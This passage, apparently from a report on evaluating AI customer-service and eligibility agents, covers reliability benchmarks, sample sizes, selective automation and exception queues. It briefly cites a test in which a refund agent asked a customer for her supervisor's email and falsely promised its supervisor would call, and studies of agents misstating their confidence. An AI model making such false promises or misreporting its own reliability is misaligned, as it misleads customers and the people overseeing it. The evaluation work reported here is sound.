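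They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, each time it attempts a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a customer words the request differently or a database is briefly unavailable. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety is how often it breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

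Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on the airline tasks.

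Newer models have not changed this finding so far. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first results covered models released up to January 2026, and the final version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate, but their reliability rose more slowly, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. On the corrected airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.83 for the model, which broke a rule in about 6% of tasks.

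The final version also corrects the consistency formula, which had given zero to any task with mixed results, so consistency scores from the earlier version are too low.

The apparent size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scoring. Every model's combined robustness score in the tracker was already at least 0.84, so that part of the average had little room to rise. A model that always succeeded would also be fully consistent, so part of the gap should close if accuracy keeps improving. The study used only 26 customer-service tasks and one software set-up for each benchmark, and it did not test GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model. The averages from Yano and colleagues don't show whether a model failed the same tasks each time, so they can't supply the missing evidence.

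Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful if a person checks its work, but could be unacceptable without that check. They suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves its pilot.

### CXBench and the skipped step

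An agent that refunded the lamp without asking the customer could still pass tau-bench, because the payment and the records would be right. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores outcome and procedure separately. It has 120 tasks, split equally across banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one example, two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer that she must confirm it in writing and where to send the confirmation. A US regulation requires that notice when the bank wants written confirmation, so only that agent passes on procedure.

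GPT-5.4 mini plays the customer. It has private facts about the case, such as that a cash machine paid out $60 but charged the account $100, and gives them to the agent during the conversation. The agent drafts the dispute, and the customer confirms the draft if the details match those facts. The benchmark's software then submits it, so the agent cannot file anything the customer has not confirmed.

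The grader first compares the final records with the expected result. To assess procedure, fixed rules check, for example, the order of the steps and whether the agent had permission to take them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluates the conversation against a checklist, which includes whether the agent promised a result it could not guarantee. A run fails on procedure if it fails any item.

Seven models attempted each task once, for 840 runs in total. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but got both the outcome and the procedure right in only 13.8%. About four out of five runs with the right outcome failed on procedure. In government benefits, 84.3% of runs had the right outcome, but only 4.3% passed both checks.

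Checking procedure as well as outcome also changed how the models compared. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%. With only 120 tasks, however, most differences between models were not statistically significant.

The 13.8% figure is not an estimate of how often these agents would comply with the law, partly because some of the rules come from companies' workflows. One such rule, in insurance, sets the order of two lookups. Agents broke it in 47 of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome but failed on procedure. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had turned regulations into rules. The project received funding from Genesys, which sells customer-service software.

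The judging model alone rejected 329 of those 466 runs, so the result depends heavily on it. One expert assessed 120 runs and agreed with the judge on 106. The judge passed ten runs that the expert failed and failed four that the expert passed, so it was slightly too lenient overall. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, and no second expert checked the first. When they replaced the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 runs, the share passing both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, though the two models could share the same errors.

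The choice of rules can greatly change a test's result. In a further test, the share of GPT-5.4's runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8% when the agent could submit drafts itself. After Yu and colleagues removed the checks tied to how the agent submitted a draft, the share was 18.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from counting the agent's own submissions as violations. A retailer could make the same mistake if it automated approvals but still tested for the rule that "a person must approve".

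### What only the retailer's own claims can show

A benchmark can help the retailer reject a weak model, compare the rest under the same conditions and identify failures to look for, such as wrong refund amounts, skipped confirmations and worse service in a second language. But it can't measure the error rate on the retailer's own claims, because its designers chose the tasks, which are not a random sample of any shop's work. If most of the retailer's claims are simple, a model with a retail score of 81% might get far more than 81% of them right. It might do worse if the retailer's photographs are poor or its courier records are incomplete.

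The retailer's policy may also be harder to find and apply than the one in the test. Sierra has added banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents, and each task requires information from about 19 of them on average. These tasks are more realistic for a company with scattered rules, but a model that succeeds with an invented bank's documents may still misapply a particular shop's 30-day limit.

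The retailer can apply these methods to its own cases. It could take 200 claims with reference answers, run each four times, and repeat the test with reworded and translated messages. Suppose the system is right every time on 180 claims, wrong every time on ten, and right in two of the four runs on the other ten. Its single-attempt accuracy is 92.5% and its pass^4 is 90%. The ten claims it always gets wrong may point to a misread rule that the retailer can correct. The ten with mixed results may include types of claim that a person should keep deciding. The retailer can then use simulated customers to test whether the system asks for confirmation before it pays, and shadow mode to measure how often it is right on incoming claims.

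## How many checked cases are enough

Suppose reference reviewers check 300 of the retailer's automated decisions and find no errors. The system might never make an error, or it might get one in every 200 decisions wrong, with none of the errors landing in the sample by chance. The retailer can't tell which from the sample, but it can calculate how high the error rate could be before a clean result becomes implausible.

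### The rule of three

If a share p of decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision has a 1 − p chance of being right. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n of them are right is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

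p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of decisions, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. This is called the rule of three, and it works well for samples larger than about 30. A sample of 300 with no errors supports the claim that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, and a sample of 3,000 with no errors supports a claim of fewer than 0.1%.

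The 95% means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would be clean no more than about one time in 20. The retailer can choose a different confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for doing so in early medical trials. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so a benefits agency that wanted this level would need about 460 clean cases to support an error rate below 1%.

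Even if the checks support an error rate of at most 1%, up to 100 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly decisions could be wrong. That may be acceptable when the decisions are about $15 boxes of fruit. An agency that stops people's benefits might want a maximum of 0.1%, which takes ten times as many checks.

A clean sample is also weak evidence if the reviewers would have missed the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a report that they found none. If the retailer's reference reviewers spot only 80% of errors, 300 clean cases support an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate instead of 1%.

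### When the sample contains errors

Most samples will contain some errors. The upper bound is still the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. If reviewers find three errors in 1,000 cases, the estimated error rate is 0.3% and the upper bound is about 0.8%.

Each error raises the number of cases the retailer needs to support a claim of less than 1%:

| Errors found | Cases needed |
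|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The retailer has to pick a row before it starts checking. If it plans for 300 cases and allows no errors, it will reject many good systems. A system that is wrong in 0.5% of cases is well within a 1% limit, but it would pass only 22% of the time. With 2,000 cases the retailer could allow 12 errors, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time. Having two reviewers check each of the 2,000 claims would cost $8,000 at the ordinary $2 a review, compared with the retailer's monthly review spending of $20,000.

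The same arithmetic shows how uncertain some earlier estimates were. The retailer sent 500 unchanged claims to blind review and expected about eight errors for the 300-error system. Eight errors in 500 are consistent with about 78 to 281 missed errors among all 9,800 unchanged claims, with a 5% risk of being wrong at each end. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 66%. For the error-free system, finding no errors in 500 claims would still be consistent with up to 59 missed errors.

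### Searching, stopping early and pooling

The upper bound applies only if the retailer settled on the system before looking at the results. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of the system's instructions, each of which produces wrong decisions 1% of the time, and checks 300 decisions from each. Any one version has about a 5% chance of showing no errors in its sample, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The retailer would naturally choose that version and report that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong.

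The same problem arises when the retailer chooses how confident the system must be to decide a claim without review. The retailer may try many cut-offs on one set of checked claims, and the one with the fewest errors will usually have done well partly by luck. Because the cut-offs share cases, the risk of a false pass is smaller than with 20 separate samples, but it can still exceed 5%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the rule on one set of claims and test it on another. Alternatively, the retailer can divide the 5% risk among the candidate rules. With 20 rules, each must pass at a risk of 0.25%, which takes about 600 clean cases instead of 300.

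Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use a refinement of this second method called the Holm correction, which takes the candidates in order of evidence, strongest first, and relaxes the requirement each time one passes. They tested it on questions about financial reports. One AI component answered each question and another scored the answer, and the first could try again if the score was too low. Human experts then judged some of the answers that passed, and Cho and Sun used those judgements to choose a passing score and a limit on attempts.

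The error limit was 5% of the released answers. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions that the system could answer without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, while errors stayed at around 1.2%. The AI did not change, so the increase came entirely from having more evidence about it. Simpler rules that released an answer after several high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

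Cho and Sun also prove that raising the passing score does not always lower the error rate in such a system, because it can change which attempt the system releases. A retailer whose agent retries its own work should therefore test a higher passing score before assuming it is safer.

Stopping as soon as the results look good also weakens the evidence. Suppose the retailer checks 299 cases and stops if it finds no errors. Otherwise it continues to 473 and stops if it has found only one error in total, and so on down the table above. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any single row's test, but about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four stages. The retailer can avoid this by fixing the number of cases in advance.

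*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents algorithms for continuous checking, which determine whether an expert should review each decision as it arrives. Their error guarantees hold even if cases are not independent or the system changes. The algorithms suit an organisation that will keep some expert reviewers, rather than one that wants a single test before removing them.

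Pooling easy and hard claims can hide a high error rate among the hard ones. Suppose the 1,000 cases with three errors consist of 950 simple damage claims, all decided correctly, and 50 refusals for suspected fraud, three of them wrong. The overall upper bound is still 0.8%, but it is about 0.3% for the simple claims and about 15% for the fraud refusals. The overall figure would also become out of date if the mix of claims changed. If fraud refusals rose from 5% to 20% of claims, the expected error rate would rise from 0.3% to 1.2% with no change in the system.

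Drug-safety specialists calculate separate limits for subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software must pass a separate test on each critical item, such as the amount or the account number, even if its average result is good. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. The retailer would similarly calculate separate limits for wrong approvals, wrong denials, and any type of claim where an error does unusual harm. Showing that the error rate is under 1% in each of four groups takes at least 300 checked cases per group, or 1,200 in all.

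### Claims that fail together

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but refund claims often come in groups. One customer may send five claims, all with dark photographs, or a courier's faulty scanner may affect a whole day's deliveries. If the system gets one of these claims wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too, so checking all of them adds less information than checking as many unrelated claims.

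Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0, cases in the same group are no more alike than unrelated cases. If ρ is 1, the system gets either every case in a group right or every case wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases the sample is equivalent to.

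Suppose the retailer's 300 clean claims came from 60 customers with five claims each:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 5% |

A sample with no errors contains no information about how errors cluster, so the retailer would have to estimate ρ from earlier mistakes or assume a cautious value.

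The effect can be much larger in tests of AI agents, because developers often run many attempts at a few tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in seven collections of agent runs. One collection had 1,280 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench on only 84 tasks and was equivalent to about 257 independent cases. Another had 520 sessions of command-line work on 13 tasks and was equivalent to about 30.

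Gan and colleagues studied how much of the judging of these runs an AI judge could take over from people. A standard method selects a confidence threshold that should have at most a 5% chance of letting errors among the automated judgements exceed a set budget. The method treats every run as independent. On 512 runs of 32 web tasks, with a ρ of 0.80, it selected a threshold that automated 98% of judgements under an error budget of 20%. The researchers then repeatedly drew tasks at random, keeping all the runs of each task together, and recalculated the error rate. It exceeded the budget in 17.5% of these resamples, 3.5 times the 5% limit.

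The failure appeared in only one real collection, so it is a warning that the standard method can fail, not a measure of how common such failures are. The method met its guarantee on the collections with mild clustering and in three simulations designed to make it fail.

Gan and colleagues' method resamples whole tasks when it chooses the threshold. In simulations, it failed to meet its guarantee in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. A simpler precaution is to use one case from each group. This left Gan and colleagues with too few cases to approve any automation, but a retailer with thousands of customers can easily check one claim per customer. The retailer would still need to look for other connections between claims, such as a shared courier or supplier.

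Decisions made in the same period can also fail together. In an earlier example, a system had a 1% chance each month that a faulty update would make every decision wrong. For that kind of failure, a month with 10,000 correct decisions counts as one case. After 12 clean months, the upper bound on the monthly risk is still about 22%, and bringing it below 1% would take almost 25 years without a failure. The retailer can't rule out such a failure by checking more claims beforehand, so it needs a way to notice and stop one quickly.

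### Automating the confident cases

A system that is not accurate enough to decide every claim may still be accurate enough to decide some of them. In selective automation, the retailer ranks claims by the system's confidence, automates those above a threshold and sends the rest to staff. Suppose it has reference answers for 1,000 claims, and the system is wrong on 30:

| Coverage | Automated claims | Errors among them | Error rate |
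|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |
| 60% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives an error–coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 3%, and the retailer would gain nothing by automating only the confident claims.

The average error rate can hide a higher rate among the claims added when coverage expands. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% adds 200 claims, including seven errors. That is an error rate of 3.5%, compared with 1.25% for all automated claims. If every error is a $60 wrong approval, reviewing those 200 claims costs $400 and saves at most $420. The final 200 claims contain 20 errors, so they are worth reviewing if staff catch enough of them.

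Suppose the retailer has set a limit of 1% and chooses the threshold that gives 60% coverage. The 0.5% in the table is a biased estimate because the retailer used the same claims to choose the threshold. The retailer should freeze the threshold, system and policy, then test them together on new claims. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test with 600 automated claims would support the 1% limit only about one time in five. A test with 2,000 automated claims would support it about four times in five, but would require about 3,300 new claims at 60% coverage.

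If the rule fails, the retailer can change it, but it must then test the new version on another fresh set of cases, because the results from the old set have already been used to choose the rule.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe a system that accepts cases scored above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to people for review. If the only aim is to get the most decisions right, a fixed number of reviews helps most on cases scored near 50%. In their simulations, each additional review helped less as the range between the thresholds widened. But they assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that exactly 95% of cases scored at 95% are genuine.

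The best thresholds also depend on how much money each kind of error loses. Under the same assumptions, and using the earlier figures of $60 for a wrong approval and $260 for a wrong denial, a $2 review would pay for itself on any claim with between a 0.8% and a 96.7% chance of being genuine. The retailer could also set the lower threshold at zero, so the system never refuses a claim by itself.

Ranking cases by confidence alone treats a $15 refund and a $900 refund the same. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents carrying out 20-action tasks and compared ways of choosing which actions to check. Ranking actions by their chance of failure left at least one seriously harmful error in 14.75% of tasks. Multiplying that chance by the harm a failure would do lowered the figure to 5.82% with the same amount of computing, but raised the share of actions sent to a person from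 6.9% to 12.6%. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each kind of check works, so the results show which ranking is better in the simulation but not how much harm it would prevent in practice.

How much a threshold can achieve depends on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. Gan and colleagues show that rescaling an AI judge's scores doesn't change how much work their method lets it take over, because the order of the cases stays the same. An overconfident system can therefore still be useful if its errors are among the cases it scores lowest. The ranking may also work in one field but not in another. With a 10% error budget, GPT-5.6 Sol could handle 70% of the judgements on one set of web tasks but none on the customer-service conversations.

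### READY

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied selective automation to a harder kind of eligibility question. It tested READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a procedure for finding the cheapest review rule that meets a chosen standard. The test used 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each of 16 AI systems had to find the evidence, apply the medical standard, give a verdict and state its confidence.

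For each system, the researchers used 375 cases to choose a confidence threshold, froze it, and tested it on the other 375. They calculated the reliability of the whole process as:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on automated cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

To qualify, a system needed a 95% lower bound above the 76% target, so an average just above 76% was not enough.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases for it to qualify, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. Across all 16 systems, how well stated confidence did this was almost unrelated to accuracy, so an organisation can't infer one from the other.

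With only 10.9% of cases under review, the GLM-5.2 process scored 76.2% on the test cases, but it did not qualify because the lower bound on that score was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review.

The study also suggests that it is risky to choose a threshold that barely meets the target. When the researchers chose thresholds that only just met the target on the first half of the cases, 46% of the resulting rules qualified on the second half. When they required an extra five percentage points on the first half, 95% qualified.

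No one reviewed the cases that the rules sent to people. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, however hard the cases were, and the review figures depend on that assumption. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each rule would still qualify, which was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. An organisation could compare its own reviewers' accuracy with that minimum, but it should test them on the uncertain cases, where people may also struggle.

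Comparing two systems at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better ranking, yet Qwen needed almost twice as much review. This was because its available thresholds were far apart, and the nearest one that met the target exceeded it by a wide margin.

The authors work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in persuading businesses that ordinary benchmarks are not enough because it sells data and evaluation services to companies that build and use AI. They do publish results that make their own measure look noisy, such as the comparison of Qwen and MiniMax. The more important limit for a retailer or an agency is the accuracy target. A process that is right 76% of the time would make 2,400 errors in 10,000 claims, and to reach even 85%, every system in the study needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

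### Match, beat or meet a limit

None of these methods determines what error rate is acceptable. An organisation could require the system to make no more errors than the reviewed process it replaces, to make fewer, or to stay below a fixed limit.

The argument for requiring the system only to match human reviewers is that claimants would be no worse off than they are now and would often get an answer sooner. A stricter standard could keep expensive human review in place even though it is no more accurate. Since no sample can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, the organisation has to name a difference it would tolerate, such as half a percentage point, and show that the system's error rate is not higher than the reviewers' by more than that. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

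Matching is also the standard that takes the fewest checked cases to test when a checkpoint already exists. The system alone and the system with review differ only on the recommendations that reviewers changed. For the 300-error system, checking those 200 cases is enough to show that dropping review would have added 100 errors that month. The retailer would not need to check the other 9,800, because any errors in them would occur with or without review.

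For the same reason, this test can't show whether both processes are bad. The system that makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 claims still has 800 after review, so a replacement that matched that result would be wrong 8% of the time. Tolerated differences can also add up, so an organisation that accepts an error rate half a percentage point higher at each of four successive changes could end up with a rate two points higher.

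One reason to require the system to be more accurate than the reviewed process is that an average error rate leaves out some risks. An automated system can make thousands of identical errors before anyone notices, and fraudsters can learn its rules. A clearly lower measured error rate would provide some margin for these risks. However, an equally accurate system may already be an improvement if it saves money or shortens the wait. The organisation could also reduce the risk of a mass failure directly by limiting how many decisions the system can make before someone checks a sample.

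A fixed limit on the error rate is based on what claimants are owed. Mistakes by the agency's staff do not make anyone less entitled to a benefit, so the limit should reflect the harm of an error. A fixed limit is easy to explain, and the rule of three gives the minimum number of cases to check. But the limit can be arbitrary. If it is 1% and staff are wrong 4.5% of the time, rejecting a system that is wrong 2% of the time would leave claimants with the less accurate process.

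Drug researchers sometimes estimate an upper limit on the rate of harm and also use a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 such cases even if the drug was harmless, so they added groups of patients who had not taken it. Some refund and eligibility claims are also hard for anyone to decide, so comparing the system with staff would show how many of its errors come from the claims themselves.

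In the retailer's shadow-mode test, whether the system passes depends on the standard chosen. Among 2,000 claims, the system made about 64 errors and staff working without it made about 89. The difference comes from the claims where the two disagreed, and its plausible range is 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points in the system's favour, so the system beats unaided staff. The test does not show that it meets a fixed limit of 3%. The estimate of shared errors came from only three cases, so the system's true error rate on those claims could be anywhere from 2.5% to 4.7%. The system also does not match the reviewed process if staff who check its recommendations bring the error rate down to 2%, as they did with the 300-error system.

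For small refunds, the retailer could reasonably accept a few more errors than it has now if the saving outweighs them and customers can easily get mistakes corrected. A benefits agency has a stronger reason to require both a fixed limit on wrong denials and a result no worse than the reviewed process, because the reviewed process may already deny too many valid claims, and removing review could increase that number. Lonkar argues that an organisation should set its limits before it sees the test results. Otherwise the retailer could run the shadow-mode test, find that the system had failed two of three standards, and claim that it had planned to use the third.

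## Exception queues: which cases still go to a person

Suppose the retailer's system passes its tests and begins deciding 8,000 of the month's 10,000 claims alone. The other 2,000 form the exception queue, which goes to staff before any decision takes effect. The retailer's routing rules determine which claims enter the queue.

An appeal queue holds claims that customers contest after a refusal. A random audit, covered in the next section, checks a random sample of automated decisions. If 10% of the recommendations in the exception queue are wrong, the retailer can't conclude that 10% of its automated decisions are wrong, because its rules send doubtful claims to the queue.

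### Amount and confidence

A limit on the amount sends large claims to a person, which caps the loss from any single wrong approval. But a claim's size is a poor guide to whether the recommendation is right, and a customer can get around a $200 limit by splitting $900 into five claims of $180. A retailer can prevent this by applying the limit to each customer's total over a month. A benefits agency should likewise apply its limit to the total over the whole period of an award, since a cut of $100 a month comes to $1,200 over a year.

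A confidence rule sends a claim to staff if the system's score falls below the tested threshold. This is useful for claims with dark photographs or muddled accounts of what happened. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that language models frequently misstate their confidence. The rule can still work if most wrong recommendations get low scores.

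Letting the model decide which cases to escalate is riskier. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions taken from real records, such as loan applications and hotel bookings. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated it to a person. The study estimated the level of accuracy at which each model escalated half of its predictions. For GPT-5-mini this was about 53%, so that model often acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%.

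The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 when judging whether comments were toxic. When the researchers told it the cost of an error and let it reason for longer, the share of its choices that minimised cost rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. All eight models are older than current flagship models, but a retailer that switches models would still need to measure this behaviour again. It can avoid much of the problem by enforcing the threshold in separate software.

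### Missing evidence, conflicts and suspected fraud

Some claims should go to a person because the records are incomplete or conflict. The order lookup may return nothing, or the customer may report that a parcel never arrived when the courier recorded a delivery. A system following this rule can't detect a missing record unless it was set up to check for it, and bad data can send honest customers' claims to the queue.

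A fraud rule flags signs such as a reused photograph or a pattern of similar claims. It fails when honest customers' claims show the same signs, and it does more harm if the organisation withholds their money while they wait.

HMRC, the British tax authority, made mistakes when it used travel records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. In a 2024 pilot, it first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this check removed 12% of the matches, and HMRC kept paying those families. It suspended payments to 3,656 other claimants while it made enquiries.

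HMRC dropped the early payroll check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. There were 23,794 suspensions after that, according to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament. By January 2026 HMRC had reinstated almost three-quarters of the claimants (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). Some of the travel data came from unused airline bookings, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

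The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that the record-matching pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments. But a simple check before cases entered the queue would have spared many families an interruption in payments, as would continuing to pay them until someone had looked at their case.

### Vulnerable customers and requests for a person

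An agency or retailer can send a claim to a person when the customer mentions a bereavement, a disability or having no money for food. Human review can prevent an ordinary mistake from doing these customers unusual harm. The rule misses people who don't mention their circumstances, and these may include those least able to challenge a refusal. It may also require the agency or retailer to handle sensitive health details.

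The closest evidence on such a rule concerns frustration rather than vulnerability. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard requests. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

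| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Change in duration | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | None detected |
| Customer frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in early | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

After a handover for frustration, customers were also six percentage points more likely to contact the platform again about the same issue within a week. These handovers came late in the conversation, and workers then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Some of the gap may arise because frustrated customers might give low ratings to anyone, and the researchers did not limit the comparison chats to frustrated customers. Still, a retailer that waits for an angry message before involving a person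 is probably waiting too long.

A customer's request for a person can reveal errors that the system's own checks miss, and UK law requires the retailer to honour it after a significant automated decision. The rule doesn't help customers who don't know they can ask, or those whose request the system only appears to honour. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automated checks, counts a request as honoured if the customer gets a transfer to a live person or a support ticket that a person will handle, but not if they get only a phone number or a general help page.

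*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund test in which an agent that had to escalate a claim asked the customer for her own supervisor's email address. When she objected, it promised that its supervisor would contact her within a business day. The retailer should therefore check that each escalation request creates an entry in the queue. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that uses the conversation to identify possible handovers but applies fixed rules to determine whether they happen. This prevents a stray word from causing a transfer, but the rules must not block a customer who has a right to reach a person.

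### Proposed denials

If every proposed denial goes to a person, the system can't wrongly refuse anyone by itself. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, requiring its test refund agent to escalate a claim instead of refunding it if the customer is not eligible.

The rule uses a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, the system recommended approving 8,500 of 10,000 claims, so possible denials could fill up to 1,500 of the 2,000 places in the queue, or three-quarters. Reviewers might then confirm them without checking, like the managers who barely glanced at low-scoring job candidates. A system can also turn customers away without proposing a denial, for instance by asking for new photographs until they give up. The queue should therefore include claims abandoned after repeated requests for evidence, as well as partial refunds.

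### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong recommendation with a high confidence score. Suppose for a moment that the retailer uses only the confidence rule and sends the least confident 20% of claims to staff. In the earlier set of 1,000 test claims, the system made 10 errors on the 800 most confident and 20 on the other 200. At the same rates, a month of 10,000 claims would look like this:

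| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 7,900 | 100 |
| Sent to a person | 1,800 | 200 |

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses the same four groups to calculate costs. Reviewing the 1,800 correct recommendations in the queue takes staff time without improving any decision. Reviewing the 200 wrong ones also takes staff time, but it can prevent the loss they would cause. The 100 confident errors never enter the queue, so they take no staff time, but they take effect in full however well reviewers do their work.

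*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests AI systems that grade other systems' answers, reports the share of each system's errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more. If the retailer's threshold were 0.9, that share would be one-third for its system. A low share is good only if the system is often confident, because a system that rarely scores that high will make few confident errors but won't let the retailer automate many decisions.

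Raising the threshold would catch some of the 100 errors, but people would have to review more cases. Rules that ignore the confidence score can catch some kinds of error more reliably. The denial rule catches every confident wrong denial, and the amount limit catches confident wrong approvals of large claims. But a confident wrong approval of a $60 claim, with records that look complete, triggers none of these rules. The customer is unlikely to complain, so the retailer will probably find the error only if it checks automated decisions at random.

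### Staffing the queue

Each exception takes a reviewer 12 minutes, so 2,000 of them take 400 hours a month. The retailer's four reviewers each have 130 hours a month for this work, so the queue takes up 77% of their 520 hours. At $30 an hour the reviews cost $12,000, compared with $20,000 when staff reviewed everything, so automating 80% of the claims has cut the cost of review by only 40%.

Reviews used to average four minutes because most claims were easy. For example, 8,000 claims might have taken two minutes each and 2,000 might have taken 12. Now that the retailer has automated the easy claims, the remaining 2,000 would need 400 hours of review. A manager who planned for four minutes per claim would have set aside only 133 hours, or about a month of one reviewer's time.

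The handover can add time because the reviewer has to work out what the system has already done. Staff also lose the simple claims that gave them a rest and kept them familiar with ordinary cases. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise could lose skills and become exhausted by a constant stream of frustrated customers. In the Taobao experiment, workers also handled some chats alone, and ratings for those chats rose slightly.

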